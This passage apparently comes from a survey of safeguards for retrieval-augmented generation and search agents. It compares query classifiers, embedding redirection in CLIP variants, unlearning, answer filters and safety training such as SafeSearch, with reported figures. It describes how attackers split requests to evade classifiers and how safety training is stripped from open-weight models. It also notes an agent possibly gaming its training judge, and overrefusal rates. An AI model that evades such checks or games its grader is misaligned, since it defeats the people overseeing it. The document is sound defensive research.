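Having a slower model review only the flagged queries could help. If it had the same error rates as the first classifier and made independent mistakes, it would flag 9,025 malicious queries and 999 harmless ones, for a precision of 90%. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. For example, both models would probably flag a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose because it resembles a malicious query.

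An average false-alarm rate can hide a serious problem for certain professions. A doctor may ask how much of a drug would kill a child because one has just swallowed some. A journalist may look for an extremist group's manifesto, and a company's security staff may look for working attack code to test their own systems. Suppose such people send 2% of a service's ten million queries, or 200,000, and all 100,000 of the classifier's false alarms fall on them. The classifier would then block half of their queries without wrongly blocking anyone else's. Testers should measure false alarms on such questions as well as on ordinary traffic.

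The operator's response to a flagged query matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. A precision of 9% is acceptable for showing a helpline, but not for refusing to search. As an intermediate response, the operator could send flagged queries to a more cautious generator or exclude only the most dangerous part of the corpus.

Malicious users can also avoid detection by leaving out their purpose or by splitting a request into questions that each look harmless. A classifier that checks one query at a time will miss both. Even when an operator blocks unsafe queries, the effect may be small, as Zhan and colleagues found with search agents.

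### Redirecting unsafe queries

Developers can retrain the retriever so that the embedding of an unsafe query is close to those of safe content, instead of blocking the query. Researchers have developed this idea mainly for CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for text and another for images, and both produce embeddings in the same space, so a caption's embedding is close to that of a matching picture. A retriever built on CLIP can find images from a description or captions from an image.

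Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Safe-CLIP*. They built 165,000 sets, each containing a safe image, its caption, and an unsafe version of both. The safe images and captions came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They trained a language model to rewrite each caption into an unsafe one about a similar scene, then used an image generator to illustrate it. The sets covered 20 categories, including violence, nudity, theft and drug use.

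They then trained CLIP to treat each unsafe item as if it were its safe counterpart. For captions, the two simplest terms of the loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{redirect}} = -\cos\big(T(t^*),\, T_0(t)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} = -\cos\big(T(t),\, T_0(t)\big)$$

Here *t* is a safe caption, $t^*$ its unsafe version, *T* the text network in training and $T_0$ a frozen copy of the original. The first term pulls the unsafe caption to where the safe one used to be. The second keeps the safe caption in place, so ordinary searches still work. Equivalent terms do the same for images, and two contrastive terms keep captions close to the right images.

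Poppi and colleagues tested the result on real pictures by mixing 1,000 unsafe images from each of three sources with 10,000 ordinary images and searching them with unsafe captions. For images from NudeNet, a collection of nude photographs, the method cut the share of searches with an unsafe top result from 57.1% to 8.4%. For SMID, a collection that shows harm and discrimination, their figures give reductions of only 31 points in searches for images and 7 points in searches for text, although they report reductions of more than 45 and 30 points in all three settings. The method worked best on nudity, the category least like the instructions that a malicious user of a text retriever would want.

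The same paper suggests that cleaning the training data is not enough. A version of CLIP trained on data filtered to remove sexual and violent material still returned an unsafe top result for 55.6% of the NudeNet searches. The two models differ in other ways, but a retriever apparently doesn't need to train on much unsafe material to be good at finding it.

### Choosing a better target

Safe-CLIP pairs each unsafe item with one fixed safe counterpart, and some of the pairs are poor. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a gun on a table next to a child, which is paired with a caption about a cake next to some fruit. A caption about a child at a table with food would be closer, but the contrastive loss can treat it as a wrong answer and push the unsafe caption away from it.

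SafeR-CLIP instead pulls each unsafe item towards the most similar safe caption in the whole dataset. For an unsafe image $v^*$ with unsafe caption $t^*$ and nearest safe caption $\hat{t}$, one term of the loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + e^{\cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(t^*)) \,-\, \cos(V(v^*),\,T_0(\hat{t}))}\Big)$$

where *V* is the image network. If the image has a similarity of 0.3 to the unsafe caption and 0.1 to the safe one, the loss is about 0.80. If training reverses the two, it falls to about 0.60. The unsafe caption is the only one that the image moves away from, so other suitable captions stay where they are. Training begins with the pairs that are already similar and adds harder ones later.

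Yousaf and colleagues also measured the loss of performance in ordinary use. The table shows, as percentages, how often each version ranked the right safe item first in a test based on COCO, and its average accuracy on 11 image classification tests.

| Model | Text to image | Image to text | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8 | 39.9 | 74.3 |
| CLIP trained further on safe pairs only | 54.5 | 54.9 | 67.3 |
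| Safe-CLIP | 49.1 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 52.0 | 51.5 | 60.2 |

Compared with the version trained only on safe pairs, Safe-CLIP lost 5 to 6 points on ordinary search and SafeR-CLIP lost about 3. Safety training seems to improve ordinary search when the comparison is with the model before any further training. That comparison is less fair, because the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, so any further training on that collection helps. On a second test with other photographs, SafeR-CLIP lost almost nothing.

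Classification accuracy fell more, with Safe-CLIP scoring 22 points below the original model. Training on safe pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 points. A retriever can therefore do well on searches like those in its training data while getting worse elsewhere, and a test that used only similar searches would miss the decline.

### Labelling text and images separately

In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) found another flaw in the training data. The earlier method treats every generated item as unsafe, but an image generated from an unsafe caption about fraud may show an ordinary office. In their new dataset of 195,000 sets, only 52.3% of the generated pairs had both an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. Treating the rest as fully unsafe would teach the model to move harmless content.

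They therefore labelled each caption and image separately. During training, safe items stay close to their original positions, while unsafe ones move towards their safe counterparts. If only one half of a pair is unsafe, only that half moves. If both are unsafe, an additional term keeps them consistent with each other. People agreed with 86% of the automatic labels for captions and 81% of those for images.

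The table shows how often an unsafe query returned an unsafe top result in the tests. ShieldCLIP has an advantage on the generated test, which comes from the same dataset as its training data.

| Model | Generated, text to image | Generated, image to text | NudeNet, text to image | NudeNet, image to text | SMID, text to image | SMID, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 95.2 | 95.4 | 57.1 | 65.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 |
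| Safe-CLIP | 62.9 | 71.2 | 8.2 | 28.8 | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 21.0 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 | 52.7 |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The new data and the new loss both contributed. When Poppi and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP on the new data, its rate in the first column fell from 62.9% to 34.9%. ShieldCLIP, which uses the new loss, had a rate of 34.5% when trained on the old data and 3.5% when trained on the new data.

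SafeR-CLIP's results vary widely between tests. In this test, it returned unsafe captions for 70.3% of the NudeNet images, compared with 65.6% for the original CLIP. In Yousaf and colleagues' own test, which used images from the same source, the rates were 10.7% for SafeR-CLIP and 94.1% for the original CLIP. The set-ups must have differed, because the original CLIP's rate changed too. Rates from separate papers are therefore not comparable, and a safety score from a single test is not reliable.

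A low rate of unsafe results in one direction can come from a broken model. A version of ShieldCLIP trained without the contrastive terms never returned an unsafe image for an unsafe caption, but returned an unsafe caption for every unsafe image.

ShieldCLIP's classification accuracy averaged less than two points below the original's over six tests, but the losses were uneven. Accuracy at identifying dishes in photographs, a task with no obvious connection to safety, fell from 88.1% to 79.5%. Giving redirection more weight in training reduced unsafe results further, but it also made an image generator that used the text network follow its prompts less closely.

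### What would differ for text

Nobody appears to have published a text retriever trained on matched safe and unsafe pairs in this way. The nearest equivalent is LLM2Vec-Gen, whose response-based embeddings made harmful passages harder to find, though many could still be found.

Choosing the safe counterpart is difficult. A photograph of a child at a table with a gun still makes sense if the gun is removed, but instructions for making a poison have no obvious safe version. Developers would have to decide whether a request for them should lead to first aid, the history of the substance or a crisis line. They would also need many thousands of harmful passages, which they could generate with a language model, as BehnamGhader and colleagues did for their test.

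Harmful text is also harder to recognise than a violent picture. Two passages on the same toxin may share almost all their vocabulary, even though only one gives the quantities. A doctor and a poisoner may type the same words, in which case their queries have the same embedding and redirection will move both. A test would have to check that malicious queries no longer retrieve harmful passages, and that closely related harmless queries, such as one about an antidote, still retrieve the relevant ones.

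Many retrievers use one network for both queries and passages, which can cause a further problem. If training moved the request for a poison recipe to where the request for first aid was, and the recipe to where the first-aid passage was, the request and the recipe would still be close together, and the retriever could still match them. In the image tests, however, safe candidates usually ranked first in searches from text.

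For text, retraining only the query encoder and leaving the passage embeddings unchanged might be safer. The embedding of a malicious query would then move away from that of the recipe, and the operator would not have to embed the whole corpus again. This suggestion is based only on how the loss works, and no published test shows that it would succeed.

### Unlearning particular results

Redirection changes how a retriever handles a whole class of queries, while unlearning lowers the scores of specific query-document pairs. Hou, Finke and Cosma (2024) developed it in *Neural Machine Unranking* for privacy requests and outdated information. For example, a search for EU member states should no longer return a page that lists the United Kingdom.

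If nobody should see a document, deleting it from the index is simpler than unlearning. Unlearning is useful when the document should remain available for some queries. A toxicology page might answer a question about antidotes as well as one about undetectable poisons, and the operator may want the retriever to return it only for the first. Unlearning of this kind resembles delisting on the web, except that the operator changes the model instead of keeping a list of exceptions.

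Hou and colleagues call pairs entangled when the same query or document appears in one pair that the model should forget and another that it should keep. Their method lowers the scores of unwanted pairs while holding steady the scores of entangled pairs that should be kept and of unrelated pairs. It stops once the unwanted documents have fallen to a chosen rank. When the loss left out the entangled pairs, the model also became much worse at ordinary searches.

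Retraining the model without the unwanted pairs isn't always enough, because a retriever can match a query and a document that were not paired in its training data. This matters particularly for malicious search, where the retrievers that BehnamGhader and colleagues tested easily found Mistral-generated articles that they had not been trained on. Developers therefore have to actively lower the scores of unwanted pairs, and the largest reduction that Hou and colleagues tried took longer than retraining from scratch in most cases.

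### When a gap gives something away

Removing a passage from search results can reveal that it was there. Suppose a user searches for ten chemicals, and the first nine searches return five passages each but the tenth returns only three. The user may conclude that the operator has hidden two passages and that they are worth finding. Filling the gap with the next passages in the ranking makes the deletion harder to notice, but those passages may be less relevant or misleading. Someone who saved the earlier results could still detect the deletion by comparing them with the new ones.

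Hou, Finke and Cosma (2024), in *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking*, try to solve this by putting a substitute in the same position. For each unwanted document *d*, they choose a substitute $d'$ and train the new model so that

$$f_{\text{new}}(q,d) \approx \text{a low score}, \qquad f_{\text{new}}(q,d') \approx f_{\text{old}}(q,d)$$

where *f* is the relevance score, and all other scores should stay the same. If a poison recipe scored 12 and a first-aid passage scored 2, the recipe might fall to 1 while the first-aid passage rises to 12. The list keeps its length, and the other results keep their positions.

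In tests on four ranking models and two datasets, the method took about 46% as long as retraining. Hou and colleagues measured forgetting by the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when an unwanted document always comes first and 0.1 when it always comes tenth. The average was 0.07 for unwanted queries and 0.04 for unwanted documents, roughly equivalent to ranks 14 and 25. Performance on new queries was almost the same as after retraining (0.46 compared with 0.47).

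Rank 14 is low enough to keep a document out of a prompt with five passages, but not out of the top 20 that a reranker might check. Each query in the test had only about 100 candidate documents, so in a corpus of millions the same low score could mean a much lower rank. The researchers chose the unwanted pairs and the substitutes at random. The results don't show whether the method works on a whole subject, or whether a malicious user could recover the document by rewording the query.

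Substitution also hides the removal from honest users, such as a doctor looking for a toxicology paper. Google is more open about delisting in Europe. It shows a general notice for most searches for a name, whether or not it has removed anything, so users learn that removal is possible but can't tell from the notice whose results have changed.

These safeguards hide little when the corpus is public. A malicious user could search the same text with an unmodified retriever, compare the results, and infer from the missing passages what the operator considers most dangerous.

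### Letting a retriever return nothing

A minimum similarity score lets a retriever return an empty list. By itself it does little against malicious queries, but it could work better with redirection. Suppose a request for a poison recipe has a similarity of 0.80 to the recipe and 0.60 to a first-aid passage. If redirection changes these to 0.40 and 0.75, a cutoff of 0.5 excludes the recipe and keeps the first-aid passage. If the corpus contains no suitable safe passage, the retriever returns nothing.

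The right cutoff depends on the model. Hou and colleagues point out that the relevance scores of ranking models have no common scale, so a score of 30 can mean a high rank in one model and a low rank in another. Cosine similarity has fixed limits, but the distribution of scores within them still differs between models. An operator therefore has to reset the cutoff after changing the retriever and test it on harmless questions with unusual wording, whose correct answers may also score low.

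If the retriever returns an empty list, a person or a search agent can rephrase the query, and the generator may answer from memory. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, generators gave the expected answer to harmful questions more often without documents than with random articles. An empty result could therefore be less safe than five irrelevant passages if the software lets the generator answer freely. The operator can avoid this by setting up the software to inform the generator that the search found nothing and instruct it not to answer from memory.

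### When users control the retriever

All these safeguards work only if whoever runs the retriever keeps them in place. An operator can enforce them on a hosted service, where users only send queries and can't change the software. But someone who downloads an open-weight retriever can turn off the query classifier, lower the cutoff and add the missing documents to the corpus.

Retraining the weights makes a safeguard harder to remove, but probably not by much. Safe-CLIP showed this by accident with a different kind of model. To generate unsafe captions, the researchers trained Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had taught to refuse such requests, on just 100 pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, and this was enough to overcome its safety training. No similar test exists for retrievers with redirected embeddings, but a user could try to remove the safeguard with ordinary contrastive training on queries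 and harmful passages that answer them.

Most users wouldn't even need to retrain. The three CLIP projects designed their networks to fit into systems built for the original, which makes it just as easy to put the original back. Text retrievers are less interchangeable, because each needs its own embeddings of the corpus. But creating these is cheap for someone who has the text. Embedding a token takes about two operations per parameter, so for 20.5 million passages of 100 tokens each and a retriever with 270 million parameters, the total is

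$$2 \times (2.7 \times 10^{8}) \times (2.05 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations}$$

A graphics card that manages $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second would finish in about 15 hours.

Developers can add safeguards to new open-weight retrievers, but they can't withdraw copies of earlier ones, which can already find most of the harmful passages in AdvBench-IR. When people search their own collections, limiting access to the most dangerous documents is therefore likely to prevent more harm than changing the retriever. The operator of a hosted service controls the corpus, the query and the ranking, and can add safeguards at each point so that even a weak one catches some of what the others miss.

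## Safeguards after retrieval and around the system

After the retriever returns a harmful passage, the operator can remove it before the generator reads it, or block the generator's answer. Developers can also train the generator to handle retrieved text more safely. The operator also decides who may search the corpus and how often.

### Filters on retrieved passages

Zhan and colleagues tried two simple filters on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent they had trained for accuracy. The document filter removed unsafe documents from the search results, and the search block skipped any search with an unsafe query. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on their three sets of requests, one of which, WildTeaming, uses role-play and similar tactics.

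| Requests | No filter | Document filter | Search block |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 36.3 | 35.2 | 31.1 |
| Mixed set | 32.4 | 31.7 | 30.5 |
| WildTeaming | 87.3 | 85.7 | 84.7 |

The effect of the document filter is no larger than the variation between runs. Neither filter can help when the agent answers from memory, and this agent answered 31% of the StrongREJECT requests without searching. When it did search, it searched Wikipedia, where few passages contain a harmful answer. A document filter also leaves harmless passages in place, and An and colleagues found that these can be enough to weaken a refusal.

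The filter would probably help more on a corpus with many harmful passages, because it would remove articles like those that led to the most harmful answers in *RAG-Safety-Bench*.

In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on agents without further training, using a 120-billion-parameter model as the filter. On StrongREJECT, filtering documents lowered the 7B Qwen agent's harmful-response rate from 32.3% to 30.3%, and filtering queries lowered it to 28.1%. The filters helped more on WildTeaming, where either one lowered the rate from 86.8% to about 71%, but most responses were still harmful.

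Nawal and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 classify 1,498 web pages without seeing the user's request. It flagged only 39% of the pages that provided what the user wanted, and 19% of the pages that opposed the request. An operator who used it to filter pages would therefore keep most of the dangerous ones and lose many warnings and fact-checks.

The researchers also replaced each page with a 400-word summary by GPT-4o. Across six models, the share of responses that scored at least 3 out of 5 for harm fell from 46.9% with whole pages to 38.9% with summaries, compared with 22.2% without a page. Only Llama-3.1-8B's share fell back to its no-page level. A faithful summary keeps the page's subject, which seems to be what weakens refusals. This may also be why selecting the most relevant chunks of each page with BM25 made almost no difference.

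### Filters on answers

A filter on the answer works whether the harmful content came from a retrieved passage or from the model's own knowledge. Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 each request together with the model's response and counted every flagged response as a refusal. The table shows percentages averaged over eight models. The starting rates differ slightly from those in the paper's main test.

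| Arrangement | Harmful, no filter | Harmful, with filter | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6 | 3.6 | 7–9 |
| Page in the prompt | 37.9 | 5.0 | 14–18 |
| Model fetches the page and answers in one step | 46.4 | 5.1 | 21–25 |
| Model fetches the page, then answers in a second step | 38.1 | 4.3 | 15–19 |

When the model fetched a page, the filter removed almost nine in ten harmful responses, far more than summarising did. Nawal and colleagues stress that even with the filter, the rate of harmful responses was higher with retrieval (5.1%) than without it (3.6%). But a system with retrieval and the filter was much safer than one with neither, which gave harmful responses 24.6% of the time.

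The filter also has a high rate of false alarms. The test measured them on responses to harmful requests, so they would probably be less frequent on ordinary traffic, where fewer answers concern dangerous subjects. The test didn't include users who try to get past the filter, for example by asking for the answer in code words. The filter also makes replies slower, because the software has to hold back each answer until it has been checked.

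### Classifiers that also read the passages

It seems sensible to let a classifier read the request and the retrieved page together, because "Summarise this page" is harmless or dangerous depending on the page. Nawal and colleagues tested this with 577 pairs of a harmful request and a relevant page. They then kept the pages but replaced each request with a neutral request for a summary. To check for false alarms, they added 488 trivia questions with matching Wikipedia pages. The table shows the percentage that Llama Guard 3 flagged.

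| Request | Request alone | Page alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 97.1 | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Neutral request for a summary | 0.0 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| Harmless trivia question | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

The classifier did 11 points worse on harmful requests when the page was added. When the page looked safe by itself, the classifier let through about a fifth of the requests that it had flagged when it saw them without the page. An operator would do better to check the request separately.

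Nawal and colleagues treat the classifier's 35.0% flag rate for neutral requests as a weakness, because someone could obtain dangerous material by asking for a summary. That concern is strongest for pages that provide what a malicious user wants, and the classifier flagged 42.2% of those. Many of the other pages argue against the harmful act, and a summary of those is usually harmless. The classifier should therefore flag well below 100% of neutral requests, but the test doesn't show what the right rate is.

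Harmless passages mislead other classifiers too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful queries. Each classifier judged every query alone and then with five Wikipedia passages retrieved by BM25. On average, adding the passages changed a classifier's verdict on 10.9% of queries, and 72% of these changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with changed verdicts on 24% of queries. When the classifiers judged answers instead of queries, adding the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts, and 64% of the changes in a hand-checked sample were for the worse.

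A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. On harmless queries that look dangerous, the passages mostly corrected false alarms. This suggests that encyclopedia text pushes a classifier towards a "safe" verdict, whatever the query.

More reasoning cut the rate of changed verdicts only slightly, by about 0.5 points for queries and 1.5 points for answers in the larger gpt-oss model. Telling the classifiers to ignore the passages also reduced the number of changes, but for four of the five classifiers, a larger share of the remaining changed query verdicts were changes for the worse. The simplest remedy is to give the classifier only the user's question and the finished answer.

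### Training an agent to search safely

Zhan and colleagues also trained agents to be safe and accurate at the same time. Their method, SafeSearch, uses reinforcement learning on a mixture of 79,168 ordinary questions and 12,204 harmful requests. For an ordinary question, the agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the reference answer. For a harmful request, the reward is

$$R = 0.5\Big(s + 0.01\sum_{t} 0.9^{\,t-1}\,v_t\Big)$$

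apart from a small penalty for bad formatting. Here *s* depends on the final answer. An unsafe answer gets −1.5, and a safe one gets between 1 and 4 for helpfulness. The value $v_t$ is 1 if the agent's *t*-th search query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe.

Suppose someone asks how to launder money. A flat refusal without a search has *s* = 1 and gets a reward of 0.5. If the agent looks up the legal penalties and explains them usefully, *s* might be 3, and the reward is $0.5(3 + 0.01) = 1.505$. If it searches for laundering methods and then gives the same explanation of the penalties, the reward is $0.5(3 - 0.035) = 1.4825$. If it explains the methods, the reward is negative.

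The table shows how the 7B agent did on StrongREJECT, and what happened when the researchers removed parts of the reward.

| Training | Harmful responses (%) | Helpfulness of safe responses (1–4) | Requests with a search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 36.3 | 2.24 | 68.6 |
| SafeSearch | 0.2 | 2.65 | 4.9 |
| Without the query reward | 5.8 | 2.36 | 27.9 |
| Without the helpfulness reward | 1.6 | 1.70 | 19.9 |
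| Without either | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.4 |

An agent rewarded only for a safe final answer was just as safe, but mostly because it refused without explanation. The helpfulness reward encouraged better responses than an unexplained refusal, and the query reward kept the searches for those responses from turning harmful. The query reward had a surprisingly large effect, given how small it is next to the reward for the final answer. Every weight above zero that the researchers tested for it gave safer and more helpful responses on average than a weight of zero.

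SafeSearch training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. The SafeSearch agent answered 54.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly, the same as the agent trained only for accuracy. On HotpotQA, the SafeSearch agent answered 39.8% correctly, compared with 38.3% for the other agent.

The last column of the table shows that the SafeSearch agent searched for fewer than one in twenty of the harmful requests, so it learned mainly not to use the search tool. That is a good habit, but as a result the test hardly measures how the agent behaves once harmful passages are in its prompt. The habit would not help in plain RAG, where the software always searches.

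Even without such training, some models rarely search the web in response to harmful requests. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models harmful requests, suggested consulting the web and provided an optional search tool. OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool for 1.4% of requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and Qwen-2.5-3B for 85.1%. A search isn't necessarily harmful, since a model may look up a helpline or a law.

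### How well the training results hold up

The figure of 0.2% depends on the judge. Zhan and colleagues used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, to reward the agent during training and to grade it afterwards, so the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses, the harmful-response rate was 5.9% instead of 0.2% on StrongREJECT and 15.7% instead of 1.9% on WildTeaming. Claude agreed with human graders more often than GPT-OSS-20B did (94.3% compared with 89.1% of 192 responses). The improvement was still large with the stricter judge, because the agent trained only for accuracy had rates of 40.6% and 91.5%.

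The harmful requests used for training came from WildTeaming's training set, so a low rate of harmful responses on the WildTeaming test is weaker evidence of safety than a low rate on unfamiliar requests. The smaller 3B agent improved less and still gave harmful responses to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests and 15.0% of the StrongREJECT ones. The researchers tested no model larger than 7B and used only BM25 on Wikipedia.

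SafeSearch also made the 7B agent more likely to refuse harmless requests. It refused 12.1% of 300 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.0% for the agent trained for accuracy and 5.4% for the untrained agent. When trained without the helpfulness reward, it refused 27.3%.

Shen and colleagues got much weaker results when they used SafeSearch as a comparison for their own method. Their 7B Qwen version of SafeSearch gave harmful responses to 17.9% of the StrongREJECT requests. With Llama-3.1-8B, SafeSearch raised the rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 10.2% to 19.8%, although the average rate over all three sets fell slightly. They used a different judge and set-up, and researchers rarely tune a competing method as carefully as their own. Still, it is unclear how well SafeSearch works outside the conditions in which Zhan and colleagues developed it.

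COMPASS, Shen and colleagues' method, corrects the agent at individual steps. Software first explores many ways an agent might reach a harmful answer by searching, such as splitting the request into harmless-looking queries. A second language model estimates how likely each partial path is to end in harm. When a path ends in harm, the software looks for the earliest risky step and has the agent's own model write a safer alternative. Training then raises the probability of the safer step and lowers that of the risky one.

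COMPASS used 2,000 harmful requests, about a sixth as many as SafeSearch. Its harmful-response rate on StrongREJECT was 16.6% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama. Llama's rate without search was 4.8%, so COMPASS removed most of the harm that search had added for that model. The average rates over all three sets were higher, at 18.0% for Qwen and 14.6% for Llama.

Both methods may be insufficient when the harmful purpose is spread over many pieces of text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two reasoning models with additional safety training. The models always behaved safely when the text stated the harmful aim openly. When they had to infer it from fragments, one gave unsafe responses 18% of the time and the other 45%. The test had no retriever, but a search agent that collects material over several searches faces a similar problem.

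### Permissions at search time

Access controls work without anyone having to judge whether a text is harmful. The operator of a company's search system can store with each passage a list of who may open it, and let the retriever rank only the passages the current user may read. This stops an employee from finding colleagues' salaries or a confidential plan through search, however good the retriever is.

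The order of ranking and permission checks matters. Suppose an employee is allowed to open 10% of the company's files, and these are as likely as any others to match her query. If the software ranks all the files' passages, takes the top five and then removes those she can't access, she gets half a passage on average. She can also infer from the missing results that hidden files on the subject exist. If the software applies the permissions first, she gets the five highest-ranked passages she is allowed to read.

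An agent needs the same restriction. If it searches with an administrator's account, it can read everything and may repeat some of it to a user who isn't allowed to see it. The software also has to update the stored lists when permissions change and apply them to any summaries it has made of the files.

This control works only as well as the permissions people set, as the overshared files in Microsoft's Copilot show. It offers no protection when the dangerous text is public.

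### Logs and rate limits

An operator who records queries can notice patterns that no single query reveals. Suppose a malicious user splits a request into ten searches that look fairly harmless, so that a classifier flags each with a probability of only 30%. It flags 1% of other people's searches. If the operator reviews anyone with at least three flags in ten searches, the chance of catching the malicious user is

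$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2}\binom{10}{j}\,0.3^{j}\,0.7^{10-j} \approx 62\%$$

while only about one harmless user in 9,000 reaches three flags. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, about 84% of the people under review are malicious, compared with 9% in the earlier example of a classifier that judged one query at a time.

Real results would be worse than the calculation suggests. It assumes that the flags are independent, but a toxicologist's searches will set off the classifier repeatedly, and a careful attacker can spread searches over several accounts. The log can also harm users because it records their questions about health, money and legal problems. Operators should therefore limit who can read it and how long they keep it.

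Logs for search agents should include the queries the model writes. Yang, Padarha and colleagues found harmful searches in some cases where the model refused to answer, and a log of answers alone would miss those searches.

Rate limits help most against misuse that takes many searches, such as collecting personal data or copying a whole corpus. They don't stop someone who needs one answer from one document. Collecting the contact details of 600 professors takes an hour and a half at the speed Kim and colleagues measured. With a limit of 100 people a day, it would take six days, unless the attacker opens more accounts.

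Only the operator of a hosted service can apply either measure. None of the experiments described so far tested them against malicious users, so the case for them rests on argument rather than test results.

### Verified access to sensitive collections

An operator can distinguish a doctor from a poisoner who types the same words by checking people's identities before they search. The operator could put the most dangerous documents in a separate index restricted to people with a confirmed identity and a professional reason to use it. Databases of human genetic data have long used a similar arrangement, in which researchers apply to a committee for access.

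Nawal and colleagues use this approach for their own data, a collection of web pages paired with harmful requests. Anyone can read the documentation and scoring rules, but only identified researchers who accept terms of use can get the page addresses and stored copies.

Verified access stops anonymous and casual misuse. It also lets the operator relax the filter for professionals, so fewer of them are wrongly blocked. But an approved user can still misuse the material, and the operator loses control of any copy that someone downloads. Letting approved people search the collection without downloading it reduces that risk, although a patient user could copy it one passage at a time if there is no rate limit.

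Checks also exclude people with good reasons but no institution behind them, such as independent journalists. They make little sense for text that is easy to find elsewhere. The misuse they prevent is hard to measure because the people they deter leave no record.

### Testing the assembled system

A safety result applies to a particular combination of corpus, retriever, prompt, generator and filters. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of five generators without documents and the least safe when the prompt contained the answer article. An operator who chose it based on a test without documents would have overestimated its safety once documents were added.

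Changing the retriever can also change how well a filter works, even if the filter itself stays the same. When She and colleagues replaced BM25 with the dense retriever Contriever, all five classifiers' verdicts on harmful queries changed less often, so a dense retriever doesn't necessarily make a system less safe. For Llama Guard 2, however, a larger share of the changes were for the worse.

Only the operator can run the full test, because the developer of a retriever doesn't know which generator and corpus the retriever will be used with. The operator can put the same harmful and harmless questions to the old and new systems and record what the retriever returned, which queries the model wrote, whether the model refused and whether the filters intervened. If the new system gives harmful responses more often, the operator can repeat the test with the old system's passages in the new system's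 prompts to see whether the retriever is responsible. A second judge is worth the expense because the choice of judge changed the results for SafeSearch so much.

These tests need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harmful-response rate from 1% to 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, an operator needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.02 - 0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

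requests for each version. StrongREJECT has 313, so the expected difference between the two systems would be about three responses. Putting the same requests to both versions can reduce the number needed, because differences between requests then matter less. A small operator could also concentrate on the subjects where its corpus could do the most harm, and repeat the test when it adds new documents as well as when it replaces the retriever.
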